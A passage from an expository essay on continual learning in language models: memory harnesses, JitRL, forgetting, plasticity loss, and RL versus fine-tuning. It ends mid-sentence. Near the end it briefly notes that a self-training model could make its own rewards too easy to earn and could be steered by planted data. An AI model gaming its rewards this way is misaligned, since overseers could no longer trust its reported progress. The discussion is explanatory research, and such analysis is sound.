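A model that has read all of physics but starts each session afresh is hard to classify as a cumulative learner. It may beat any student on its first problem, because it has learned from centuries of physicists' work. But suppose it is then given a hundred problems in a new line of research, one a day. It is no better prepared on the last day than on the first, so S is zero, however much it knows. Its training may have been cumulative, if learning mechanics made quantum theory easier to learn, but that process stopped before anyone used the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning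 Overhang?*, a forum post, describes this gap well: current systems have a vast memory in their weights and another in their context window, with no pathway between them. Within one long session, the same model might pass by proving a lemma and using it later.

Human culture is clearly cumulative, although no single person holds all of its knowledge. The LIGO physicists inherited their concepts largely through writing, and a student can now learn in a semester what took its discoverers decades. This is the best precedent for a system that learns by keeping notes, but it is only a partial one. Human readers also spend years practising, which changes them, whereas a model with fixed weights can read the text but practice does not change its weights.

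### Where the knowledge goes when the weights stay fixed

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) calls the software around a model its harness. The simplest approach for a harness is to keep the whole record of the work in the context window, which in some models now holds a million tokens or more. When the window fills, the harness drops the oldest part or has the model summarize the record (compaction).

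The model can also write notes to a file and read them in the next session. Once there are too many notes to read, a retrieval program has to select some, usually by converting the current request and each note into lists of numbers and choosing the notes whose lists are closest to the request's. Designs differ mainly in how they maintain the stored notes. MemoryBank lets entries fade unless later conversations reinforce them, imitating a human forgetting curve. A-MEM stores each fact separately, so that correcting one doesn't overwrite the others.

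Some agents save working programs instead of prose. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the code for each task it completes and reuses it in later tasks. Other systems rewrite the prompt. Reflexion has the agent criticise each failed attempt and puts the criticism at the top of the prompt for the next one, while Promptbreeder generates variations on a prompt and keeps those that score best. Users of coding assistants such as Cursor do something similar by hand when they edit a project's file of standing rules.

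According to Hou and colleagues, storing knowledge takes fewer resources and the knowledge is easier to inspect as it moves from the weights to an external store and then to the context window, but recall becomes less reliable.

### One agent's week

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a small firm has an agent that looks after its billing reports. The agent writes notes at the end of each session, and a retrieval program gives it the five most similar ones at the start of the next.

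On Monday the export keeps crashing. After three failed repairs, the agent discovers that the tax authority's server refuses requests for more than 200 customers. It makes a note to process customers in batches of 200 but doesn't record why. On Tuesday somebody asks for a faster export. The agent reads the note, assumes 200 was an arbitrary choice and raises it to 1,000, and the export crashes again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes much the same problem with the coding agent Claude Code. He says it would often undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the explanation for it was missing from the summary.

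On Wednesday a customer complains about the rounding on an invoice. The agent solved this problem last month but filed the note under "statements", so the retrieval program misses it and the agent spends an hour solving the problem again. Models can also use notes that are irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note from the start of its context window, whereas Claude ignored it.

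A worse failure happens on Thursday, when a payment bounces because the bank is down, but the agent blames the currency field and records a workaround. On Friday it retrieves the note and applies the workaround to three reports. All three payments go through because the bank is working again, but the agent marks the note as reliable. Hou and colleagues identify this loop, in which an agent saves an error and then acts on it, as a central difficulty for long-running agents. Even an agent that takes careful notes will eventually save an error. If each note has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a store of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

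Also on Friday, the manager says the covering letters are a bit blunt for one client. The agent writes a note to be more diplomatic with this client, which is correct but not very helpful. A human assistant would have learned the right tone from a dozen small reactions, without being able to put it into words.

Better software can help with most of these failures by storing the reason with the rule, searching under several headings, and testing old notes before relying on them. The blunt letters are a different problem, because the knowledge was never put into words that could be stored.

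### Reinforcement learning without changing the weights

One way round the limits of written advice is to record which actions paid off. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system, JitRL, in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. After each attempt, a language model reads the record and scores every action. In the web tasks the scores run from −3 for clearly harmful to +3 for clearly useful.
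2. The program adds up the scores from each action onwards, with later ones counting for less, and stores the total together with the situation and the action.
3. In a new situation, it looks up the ten most similar stored situations.
4. It averages the totals for each action the agent could take and subtracts the average over all ten. The result estimates the action's advantage.
5. It adds a multiple of this advantage to the model's own score for the action, and the agent chooses according to the adjusted scores.

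The last step is z′ = z + βÂ, where z is the model's original score (logit) for an action, Â is the action's estimated advantage, and β sets the weight of experience relative to the original score. An action with no record sometimes gets a bonus to keep the agent exploring.

In one task the agent has to find customer reviews on the administration pages of an online shop. The model at first gives the Catalog link a score of 0.90 and the Marketing link 0.70. The reviews are under Marketing, and after some experience the scores change to 0.40 for Catalog and 1.40 for Marketing. If these were the only two links, the chance of clicking on Marketing would rise from 45 to 73 per cent.

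Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment is the best possible trade-off between raising the expected advantage and staying close to the original model. They take the advantage estimates as given in that proof, and prove separately that the estimates become accurate if the memory grows without limit and each action keeps recurring. Those conditions are hard to meet in a working week.

The main experiment used WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model and five attempts at every task. On the fifth attempt the agent succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time without any memory, 43.0 per cent with transcripts of earlier attempts in its window, and 51.4 per cent with JitRL. A fifth attempt at the same task is repetition, though, and tells us little about cumulative learning. A smaller experiment is more relevant, because there the agent could draw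 only on its experience of other tasks. It had these success rates, in per cent:

| Website | No memory | Transcripts in context | JitRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 37.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| GitLab | 37.3 | 37.8 | 38.7 |
| Map | 31.2 | 33.0 | 35.8 |
| Reddit | 36.4 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Shopping | 23.4 | 26.0 | 37.0 |

Experience with some tasks helped with others, by between 1.5 points on GitLab and 18.6 points on Reddit, which passes the first part of the test. It is much less certain that the benefit would keep growing over a hundred tasks, because much of what carries over may be the layout of the site, which an agent only has to learn once.

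Most of the improvement also seems to come from having relevant experience rather than from the reinforcement-learning rule. Putting the same retrieved memories into the prompt as text raised the average success rate on shop administration from 39.5 to 48.4 per cent, and adjusting the scores raised it to 52.3. On Reddit the corresponding figures were 39.6, 54.6 and 57.6.

The study claims that JitRL beats costly training, but its headline comparison used different models. On a held-out set of 165 WebArena tasks, JitRL scored 60.0 per cent running on Gemini, while WebRL, a method that updates the weights, scored 46.1 running on Llama-3.1-70B. When both used the Llama model, with the same training tasks and no learning during the test, WebRL won by 46.1 to 40.9. JitRL came within about five points of WebRL for about $200, compared with about $9,900 for WebRL. On a smaller Llama model, where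 both methods had to learn during the test from five attempts per task, JitRL won by 33.0 to 27.3 per cent.

The text adventure *Zork I* gives some idea of how much less experience the memory needs. With the same Qwen model, JitRL averaged 42.1 points over 50 games. GRPO, the weight-updating algorithm described earlier, averaged 40.7 with the best of seven settings, but it played 3,200 games to get there. (The appendix on this comparison credits JitRL with 53.0, which matches its score with Gemini.)

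JitRL chooses among actions that the model proposes or has taken before, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it can't discover an action that the model would never generate. This limit matters for the rest of Russell's list. JitRL also learns the wrong lesson whenever the scoring model credits the wrong step. This is the same error as Thursday's in the billing example, but expressed as a numerical score.

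### Scores for long-term memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure how far existing models were from the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. They gave equal weight to ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

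That ability has three parts. Associative memory covers links between items, including procedures such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Meaningful memory covers the gist of stories and events, such as the main conflict in a film watched last weekend. Verbatim memory covers exact details, such as an address or a grocery list.

The score of zero depends partly on what counts as memory. With a harness that saved the new standard and retrieved it on Friday, the model would format the balance sheet correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They think large context windows are an inefficient substitute for stored memory and will not be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This may not matter to someone who only needs the balance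 sheet done. Full marks would not establish cumulative learning either, since the questions test whether a system retains information, not whether it learns the next thing faster.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a follow-up from the same month, again lists zero for both models in all three parts. It combines the scores in ways that prevent a strong ability from making up for a missing one, so the zeros lower the totals much further. It doesn't test any newer models, and GPT-5 is by now several generations old. The scores are a 2025 baseline and don't show what the systems of 2026 can do with their harnesses.

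### Can a model be coached?

In June 2025, Patel made the practical case against relying on notes. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A user can't coach a model in this way and can only keep rewriting the prompt.

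He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He concluded that if progress stopped, current models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as naturally as a person does. He expected enormous effects once that happened, because one model could combine what its copies had learnt in different jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him about the bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

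Playing the saxophone is a good example of tacit skill, but it is less like office work, most of which is already done through text. One of Patel's own stories even suggests that a model can learn something tacit from text. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad. He rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, and from then on its suggestions were good. It had learnt his taste from examples, without anyone describing it. The only problem was that it lost what it had learnt when the session ended.

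The strongest reply is to let the session go on. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are also getting better at using them. Suppose a job produces 100,000 tokens of mail, documents and conversation a day. A million-token window holds two working weeks, and a year of 250 working days needs 25 million tokens. One more year of growth at the reported rate would be enough. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the path AI is on. As Hou and colleagues summarise his case, a system that combines several models with memory and retrieval could, with enough context and computation, behave just like one that learns continually.

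A limited ability to learn may also not be what holds models back in most jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's essay that he thought agents usually failed for other reasons, such as being confused or bad at carrying out long tasks. Agents have since become much better at long software projects even though their weights don't change on the job, which is some evidence for his view in software.

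In their survey, Hou and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They think memory and harness software are fast approaching the most a general assistant can do, and already achieve part of what continual learning is for, but they still expect AGI to need more. One of their reasons is that a person usually edits the rule files, so the system isn't learning from its own experience. That objection doesn't apply to JitRL and similar systems, though Hou and colleagues consider self-updating harnesses immature. Another reason is that a skill library or rule file written for one project is hard to carry over to the next. This objection seems stronger, because cumulative learning depends on that kind of transfer, and JitRL's best evidence of transfer comes from tasks on the same website.

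Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Continual Learning Bench*. They tested frontier models with several kinds of memory on sequences of expert-checked tasks, and measured what each system learnt along the way separately from what it could already do. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learnt from one task in the next. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, gives the example of coding agents that explore the same code from scratch in every session, whereas a person would stop doing so after one or two tasks. These failures support Patel's view, but plain in-context learning did better than the dedicated memory systems, which supports those who would simply make the context window longer.

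That result seems to contradict the JitRL study, where selected memories beat full transcripts. Differences between the tasks may explain this. JitRL retrieves memories by type of web page, so it treats the edit pages of two customers as the same situation. This works because websites are repetitive. In less regular work, a program that selects memories has more chances to leave out the one that matters. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) isolates the effect of leaving information out. Before each of 100 advanced tasks, an agent completes two related basic tasks, then gets either the full record of them or only a short skill summary that it wrote itself. *AhaBench* (2026) varies how much help the agent gets along the way by withdrawing demonstrations step by step.

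A longer context window would not answer every objection, even if attention and cost were no problem. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a forum post, argues that a model reading its context can only choose among hypotheses its weights already let it represent, and that the right hypothesis in a truly new subject lies far outside that set, however long the window. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a model can use a concept like Russell's "doubles" as soon as someone defines it in the prompt. The argument is more plausible for a new science with hundreds of interdependent concepts, where a student would need years of practice to think in them fluently. In that case, the model's weights would have to be updated using the record of the work.

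## Cumulative learning by changing the model itself

Adding knowledge to a model's weights requires training it beyond the point where developers would normally stop. This extra training can make the model lose abilities it already had (catastrophic forgetting) or gradually get worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

### How new training overwrites old abilities

In a neural network, the same weights help to produce French verbs, Python code and polite refusals. Each training step adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of examples, and older tasks influence the adjustment only if the batch includes examples of them.

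An invented network with two weights shows the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The old task is to turn the input (1, 1) into 2, which the network already does. The new task is to turn (1, 0) into 3. Because the second input is 0, training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but its output for the old input is 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had the capacity for both. It forgot the old task because training no longer included the old example.

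Some training examples cause much more forgetting in a language model than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. The paper finds that these answers contain many tokens where the model confidently predicted a different token. Such conflicts are much less common in text the model wrote itself. Forgetting almost disappeared on the paper's benchmarks when training ignored the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 per cent both for the model's uncertainty and for the probability it gave them.

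A model can forget even when new examples don't contradict the facts it learned earlier. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a very simple classifier and shows that correct examples can cause forgetting if they have a style peculiar to the new task. Fitting that style shifts the boundary between the classes, which makes some of the old answers wrong.

### When a network stops learning

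A network that has lost plasticity learns new examples less well, however long it trains on them. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which paired up 1,000 classes of photographs to make half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score means that the network is learning less well. Networks trained in the standard way got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they scored close to or even below a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

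A second experiment included the fresh-copy control that a test of cumulative learning needs. A network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5 per cent less accurate by the end. Forgetting does not explain this, because the network continued to train on the old classes.

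Reinforcement learning was affected too. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It did well until the first change and then got worse with each change. Even when friction stayed constant, performance collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by resetting a tiny proportion of the least-used units at every step and mildly penalizing large weights.

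These were small networks, and in 2024 a systematic study of large language models would have cost far too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models were trained on a series of languages and tested on how well they could still learn Vietnamese. This ability began to decline later in larger models, but doubling the parameters less than doubled the amount of training before the decline began. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed the same.

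Tiwari and colleagues found a more abrupt failure in a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning on maths, then started a new round on a fact-checking task. Accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. This collapse may have a different cause from the slow decline in the image networks, but it is just as damaging for a system that has to keep learning.

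### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, this leads to the weights 3 and −1, which solve both tasks. But replay requires keeping the old data and continuing to train on it, which may be expensive, or forbidden if the data is private. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a form of replay with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the models learned as much as in standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but made the models learn slightly less.

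Another method penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this term to the training error:

penalty = ½ λ Σₖ Fₖ (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θ̃ₖ is the value of weight k after the old task, θₖ is its value now, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. The penalty avoids the need to store old examples, but estimating and storing Fₖ for every weight takes extra computation and memory.

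Training with the penalty can also miss a good solution. In the small network, both weights matter equally to the old task. With a penalty as strong as the error term, training settles on weights of 2 and 1, which make both answers wrong by 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would make both answers right, but to find them, the penalty would have to account for how a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other. That takes a value for every pair of weights, and a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

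A third option is to freeze the old network and add new weights for each task. This preserves the old abilities, but the model grows with every task and needs a way to choose which added weights to use. New parts can draw on the old ones, but the old ones never improve.

Tiwari and colleagues separate fast learning from slow learning by alternating between rewriting prompts and updating weights. Their method searches for better prompts before each round of six weight updates, with a second, frozen model as the critic. It keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different problems. The model being trained then answers each question using all of these prompts, and reinforcement learning compares the answers as a single group.

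This method took a third as many training steps as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy at fact-checking and at predicting the output of programs, and about 70 per cent as many in maths. The weights also changed by up to 70 per cent less, on the measure explained below. After maths training with this method, the model could still learn the fact-checking task about as well as the original model could. However, the method requires a repeated search for prompts, guided by a second model.

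### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning may give some protection against forgetting without any of these additions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with SFT by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a simulated robot on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while older abilities hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and the difference was largest in maths.

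Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure it on questions x from the new task:

D = average over x of Σᵧ π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. D is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large if the trained model hardly ever gives answers that the original often gave.

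In one of their experiments, a small network is shown a handwritten digit, and any answer that is even when the digit is even, or odd when it is odd, counts as correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network is shown a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.60, "2" with 0.10 and "9" with 0.30. Reinforcement learning makes the wrong answer rare but keeps the ratio between the correct ones, giving about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. If an SFT data set happened to label every even digit "2", training on it might give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both trained networks are right 99 per cent of the time, but D is 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 3.25 after SFT.

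In this toy setting, a curve based on D accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. For the language models it accounted for 71 per cent. The researchers then calculated which correct labels would minimise D, and a network trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So the benefit depends on the model's state after training, and an algorithm without rewards can reach that state too.

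Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on-policy, meaning on the model's own current outputs. It can make a sampled answer more likely, but it doesn't pull the model towards answers from other sources. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from incorrect answers explained the effect instead, and found that it didn't. A method that sampled from the model and trained only on its correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while one that trained on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like SFT.

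They also proved that, under certain conditions, training with an all-or-nothing reward leads to the fully correct policy closest to the original. But they could not explain why a shift on the new task should harm performance on old ones, and did not know whether the relationship would hold for frontier models.

### How well the explanation has held up

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but they find a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss of old abilities. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative on biomedical questions, though with only six data points for each model and task. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares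 two models that had moved almost equally far by a different measure of distance. The one trained by SFT kept 83 per cent of its earlier performance, and the one that learned on its own outputs kept 95 per cent. The source of the training examples seems to affect forgetting in a way that a single measure of distance doesn't capture.

The advantage is also relative, because RL still causes some forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With the RL method GRPO, a model of 4 billion parameters averaged 59.3 per cent when tested on each task just after learning it, but 48.5 per cent across all five tasks at the end. With SFT, the average fell further, from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent.

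They argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks, since those are the answers one wants to protect. They prove that the loss on an old task can't exceed B√(HD/2), where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D the average divergence per token on that task. This guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1, 500 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 per token, the bound is still 0.5. Nobody can list all the old tasks of a general model either, which is why measuring on the new task was attractive.

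Their practical method works better than the bound might suggest. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. Its final accuracy was 67.3 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method in the study.

The most direct challenge came in November 2026 from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which argues that earlier comparisons often trained the SFT models too aggressively. With a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) and smaller batches, one model scored about 1 percentage point lower on a tool-use task but 9 points higher on its older abilities. On another test, the gentler SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

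Most of their experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) rather than with GRPO. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model with a good example in its context provides a training target for each token. This trains the model's weights so that it can do without the example what it could do with it. With careful tuning, SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SDFT still did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

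Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result, since Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings for both methods. But on-policy training now looks like one way to make it easier to keep forgetting low, rather than a requirement.

### Eight methods on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from July, compares methods that usually appear in separate studies. A learner goes through a fixed series of stages. After each one it may change its weights, its prompt or its notes, within a computing budget that is the same for all methods on that benchmark. It then takes the tests for every stage, including those still to come. If Rᵢ,ⱼ is its accuracy on test j after stage i, and stage 0 is the original model, the paper calculates two averages:

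backward transfer = average of (R_K,ₖ − Rₖ,ₖ)

forward transfer = average of (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀,ₖ)

K is the last stage. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after learning it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages have improved the learner's score on a task it hasn't trained on yet.

| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
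|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Revises the prompt after criticism and keeps the best versions |
| ACE | Notes | Edits a written playbook |
| SFT | All weights | Imitates given answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Learns new answers while staying close to its previous self |
| GRPO | All weights | Compares the rewards of its own answers |
| SDPO | All weights | Prefers its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones |
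| Cartridges | Small added memory | Condenses questions and answers it has written from a text |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights | Makes a brief update for each input |

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. In the first, the model learned tool use, then financial calculations, then biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. The model learned little with the two methods in the table's last rows.

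The second experiment tested whether a model could replace outdated facts without losing those that were still correct. Each stage had 500 facts that had changed between two copies of Wikipedia, and the test added facts that had not changed. GRPO did best of the methods that change all the weights. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the original model, with a gain of 6.2 at the second stage, and it did not get worse on unchanged facts. GEPA gained more on changed facts but got worse on unchanged ones. It also had an advantage because its search used scores from the validation facts.

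An appendix makes this result less clear. Many of the "changes" were only formatting edits, so the researchers removed them. They also rewrote the questions and gave credit for partly correct answers. In the cleaned version, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of the stable facts. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 for the original model, but GRPO preserved knowledge of the stable facts slightly better. The original benchmark also lists its 50 validation facts separately from the 500 for training. If they don't overlap, a higher score may reflect better guessing more than knowledge of the new facts.

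GRPO did badly in the third experiment, in which the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model's accuracy fell for both past and future years. A price can fall for reasons unrelated to the report, but GRPO rewards whichever answer matches the outcome. If the model answers "up" seven times and "down" once, and the price falls, the one "down" answer has the same large effect on training as a lucky success on a hard question. Such errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but each stage had only about 500 reports.

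SDFT did better, with accuracy on future years rising to about 62 per cent. By the end of the sequence, however, the only future year left is 2020, which has 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of them right about 6 per cent of the time. SDFT's success is therefore hard to confirm, whereas GRPO's failure under noisy rewards is easier to explain.

A final experiment used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's chance of finishing three steps from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. SFT raised a smaller model's chance from zero to 40 per cent, but the smaller model learned from a larger model's successful attempts, not from its own experience. The study did not test reinforcement learning on these tasks, so it can't show whether GRPO would help an agent learn from its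 own work.

### Keeping abilities and building on them

These experiments mostly ask whether a model keeps what it knew, and few of them measure whether earlier learning makes later learning easier.

| Study | Old abilities tested? | Effect of earlier training on later learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | No, the main aim was plasticity | With image classes, helped at first, then hurt |
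| Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Not tested |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes | No comparison with a fresh copy |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No comparison with a fresh copy |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Yes | Measured as a head start before training |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Yes | Ordinary RL hurt; the fast-slow method roughly matched the original model |

Forward transfer comes closest to the missing measurement, but it measures how well a model starts a new task rather than how quickly it then learns. Two models that both begin a task at 50 per cent would have the same forward transfer, even if one needed 100 examples to master the task and the other needed 1,000.

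The fast-slow result is encouraging for plasticity, but a model that learns its second task about as well as an untrained copy has not benefited from learning the first. On the test of cumulative learning, its saving S would be close to zero. Luo and colleagues' protected model gives more reason for hope. Its average on a set of outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3 per cent over the five tasks, while GRPO's fell to 53.1. They suggest that useful abilities accumulated because later training no longer erased them. This is plausible, but the tasks and benchmarks all involve images, and one or two of the tasks might have produced the whole gain.

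### A model that trains itself

So far people have chosen the training data, but a model can also write some of it, as in the Cartridges method. At each stage, Qwen3-8B reads the accumulated text and writes 8,192 question-and-answer conversations about it. Training condenses these into a small memory that the model reads before each new question, while its original weights stay fixed. In the July comparison, this method disturbed old knowledge very little but didn't help much with new tasks. Each stage also starts with a new memory, so earlier training doesn't make later training easier, even though the memory can hold more text than before.

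A more ambitious proposal is to automate reinforcement learning itself. A model that detected a weak skill would create training tasks for it, practise on them, update its weights and resume its work. Developers already train models this way, one skill at a time, so the proposal needs no new learning rule. But the model would have to arrange the tasks, rewards and computation largely on its own.

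Suppose the billing agent described earlier can't reconcile the statements of a particular bank. It would need several hundred practice statements, hard enough that it sometimes fails but not always. It could generate them by inventing payments and hiding or altering some entries. This also solves the reward problem, because the program that alters the entries can record the right answers. But invented statements may lack the peculiar errors of real ones, so the agent could become very good at reconciling them and still fail on the bank's real statements.

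The blunt covering letters are harder. Only the client can say whether a letter reads well, and the client can't judge thousands of drafts. The agent could train a second model to imitate the client's taste, but that model would have only a dozen reactions to learn from, so its scores would be very noisy. GRPO handled that kind of noise badly in the share-price experiment. A model that sets its own rewards could also make them too easy to earn, so someone would have to keep a separate test that the model couldn't change.

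The amount of computation depends mainly on how long each attempt takes. In the July comparison, a stage of GRPO training made eight attempts at each of 500 examples, or 4,000 in total, and took at most an hour on eight H100 processors. If each attempt were an hour of office work, the same stage would take 4,000 agent-hours. A thousand copies of the agent could finish in four hours if the agent could make a thousand realistic copies of the office.

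Each update would also need a check for forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the training error identified the runs that would damage old abilities, so they had to test those abilities directly. Three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and safety, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine. The check therefore need not be very large, though it can still miss damage to a skill that nobody thought to test.

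In 2024, Dohare and colleagues wrote that developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, partly because it is difficult to balance new data against old. The experiments since then have made that balance easier to achieve but have not removed the problem. A company would also have to decide whose experience should change a model that many customers share. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that a model that absorbs information quickly is easier to steer towards false beliefs with planted data.

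Even if all this worked, adding skills one by one would not necessarily be cumulative learning. The agent might need just as much practice for the hundredth bank as for the first. But reinforcement learning could build on itself if learning one skill raised the agent's initial success rate on the next. Suppose learning one bank's statements raises that rate on the next bank's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. With groups of eight attempts, the agent would then need about one-seventieth as many attempts to get its first useful comparison. Comparing the trained agent with a fresh copy on a new bank's statements would show whether this happens.

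## Learned skills as new actions

An agent that has learnt to reconcile one bank's statements still has no single "reconcile the statements" action that it can use in a plan. Giving it such actions is only one of the things people mean by discovering new actions.

An agent can package steps it already knows into a reusable skill. This doesn't expand what the agent can physically do, but it lets the agent treat a whole sequence of steps as one choice. An agent can also learn what unfamiliar controls do, like a driver pressing unlabelled buttons in a hired car, or discover a possibility that no designer listed.

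### What a skill saves

People cope with the tens of millions of motor decisions in Russell's drive to work by thinking at many levels. In the getAbstract interview, he described levels ranging from small movements of the wheel to a week-long project with colleagues. *Human Compatible* adds that plans become less detailed the further ahead they reach. While writing the chapter, Russell had planned the next few words down to the finger movements. For the rest of the day, he planned to finish a section, have lunch, write some more and watch the World Cup final, and for August he had planned little more than a move back to Berkeley.

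Learned skills can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent has to search. A task of 100 steps with 4 choices at each step has 4^100 possible sequences of actions, or about 10^60. Suppose the agent has eight skills that last about 20 steps each, and some sequence of five completes the task. There are then 8^5 possible plans, or 32,768, and a computer can try them all.

The calculation assumes the right skills already exist. If the route leads through a closed door and none of the eight skills opens doors, all 32,768 plans fail. Finding the skills also requires a search, since even a skill that is just a fixed sequence of 20 steps is one of 4^20, or about a trillion, possible sequences.

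Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that studies such skills, in *Discovering Temporal Structure*. They warn that working out a task's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent reuses the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs a million attempts to find a set of skills, and that the skills reduce the attempts needed for each new task from 50,000 to 10,000. The agent would make up the initial million attempts after 25 tasks.

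A skill can also be too rigid. The survey gives the example of a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. A robot that can only call its standard door-opening skill may never get through. If it has kept its primitive actions, it can still work out the jiggle, but it has to search through more possibilities.

### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave skills their standard mathematical form in 1999. They called a skill an option and defined it by three parts:

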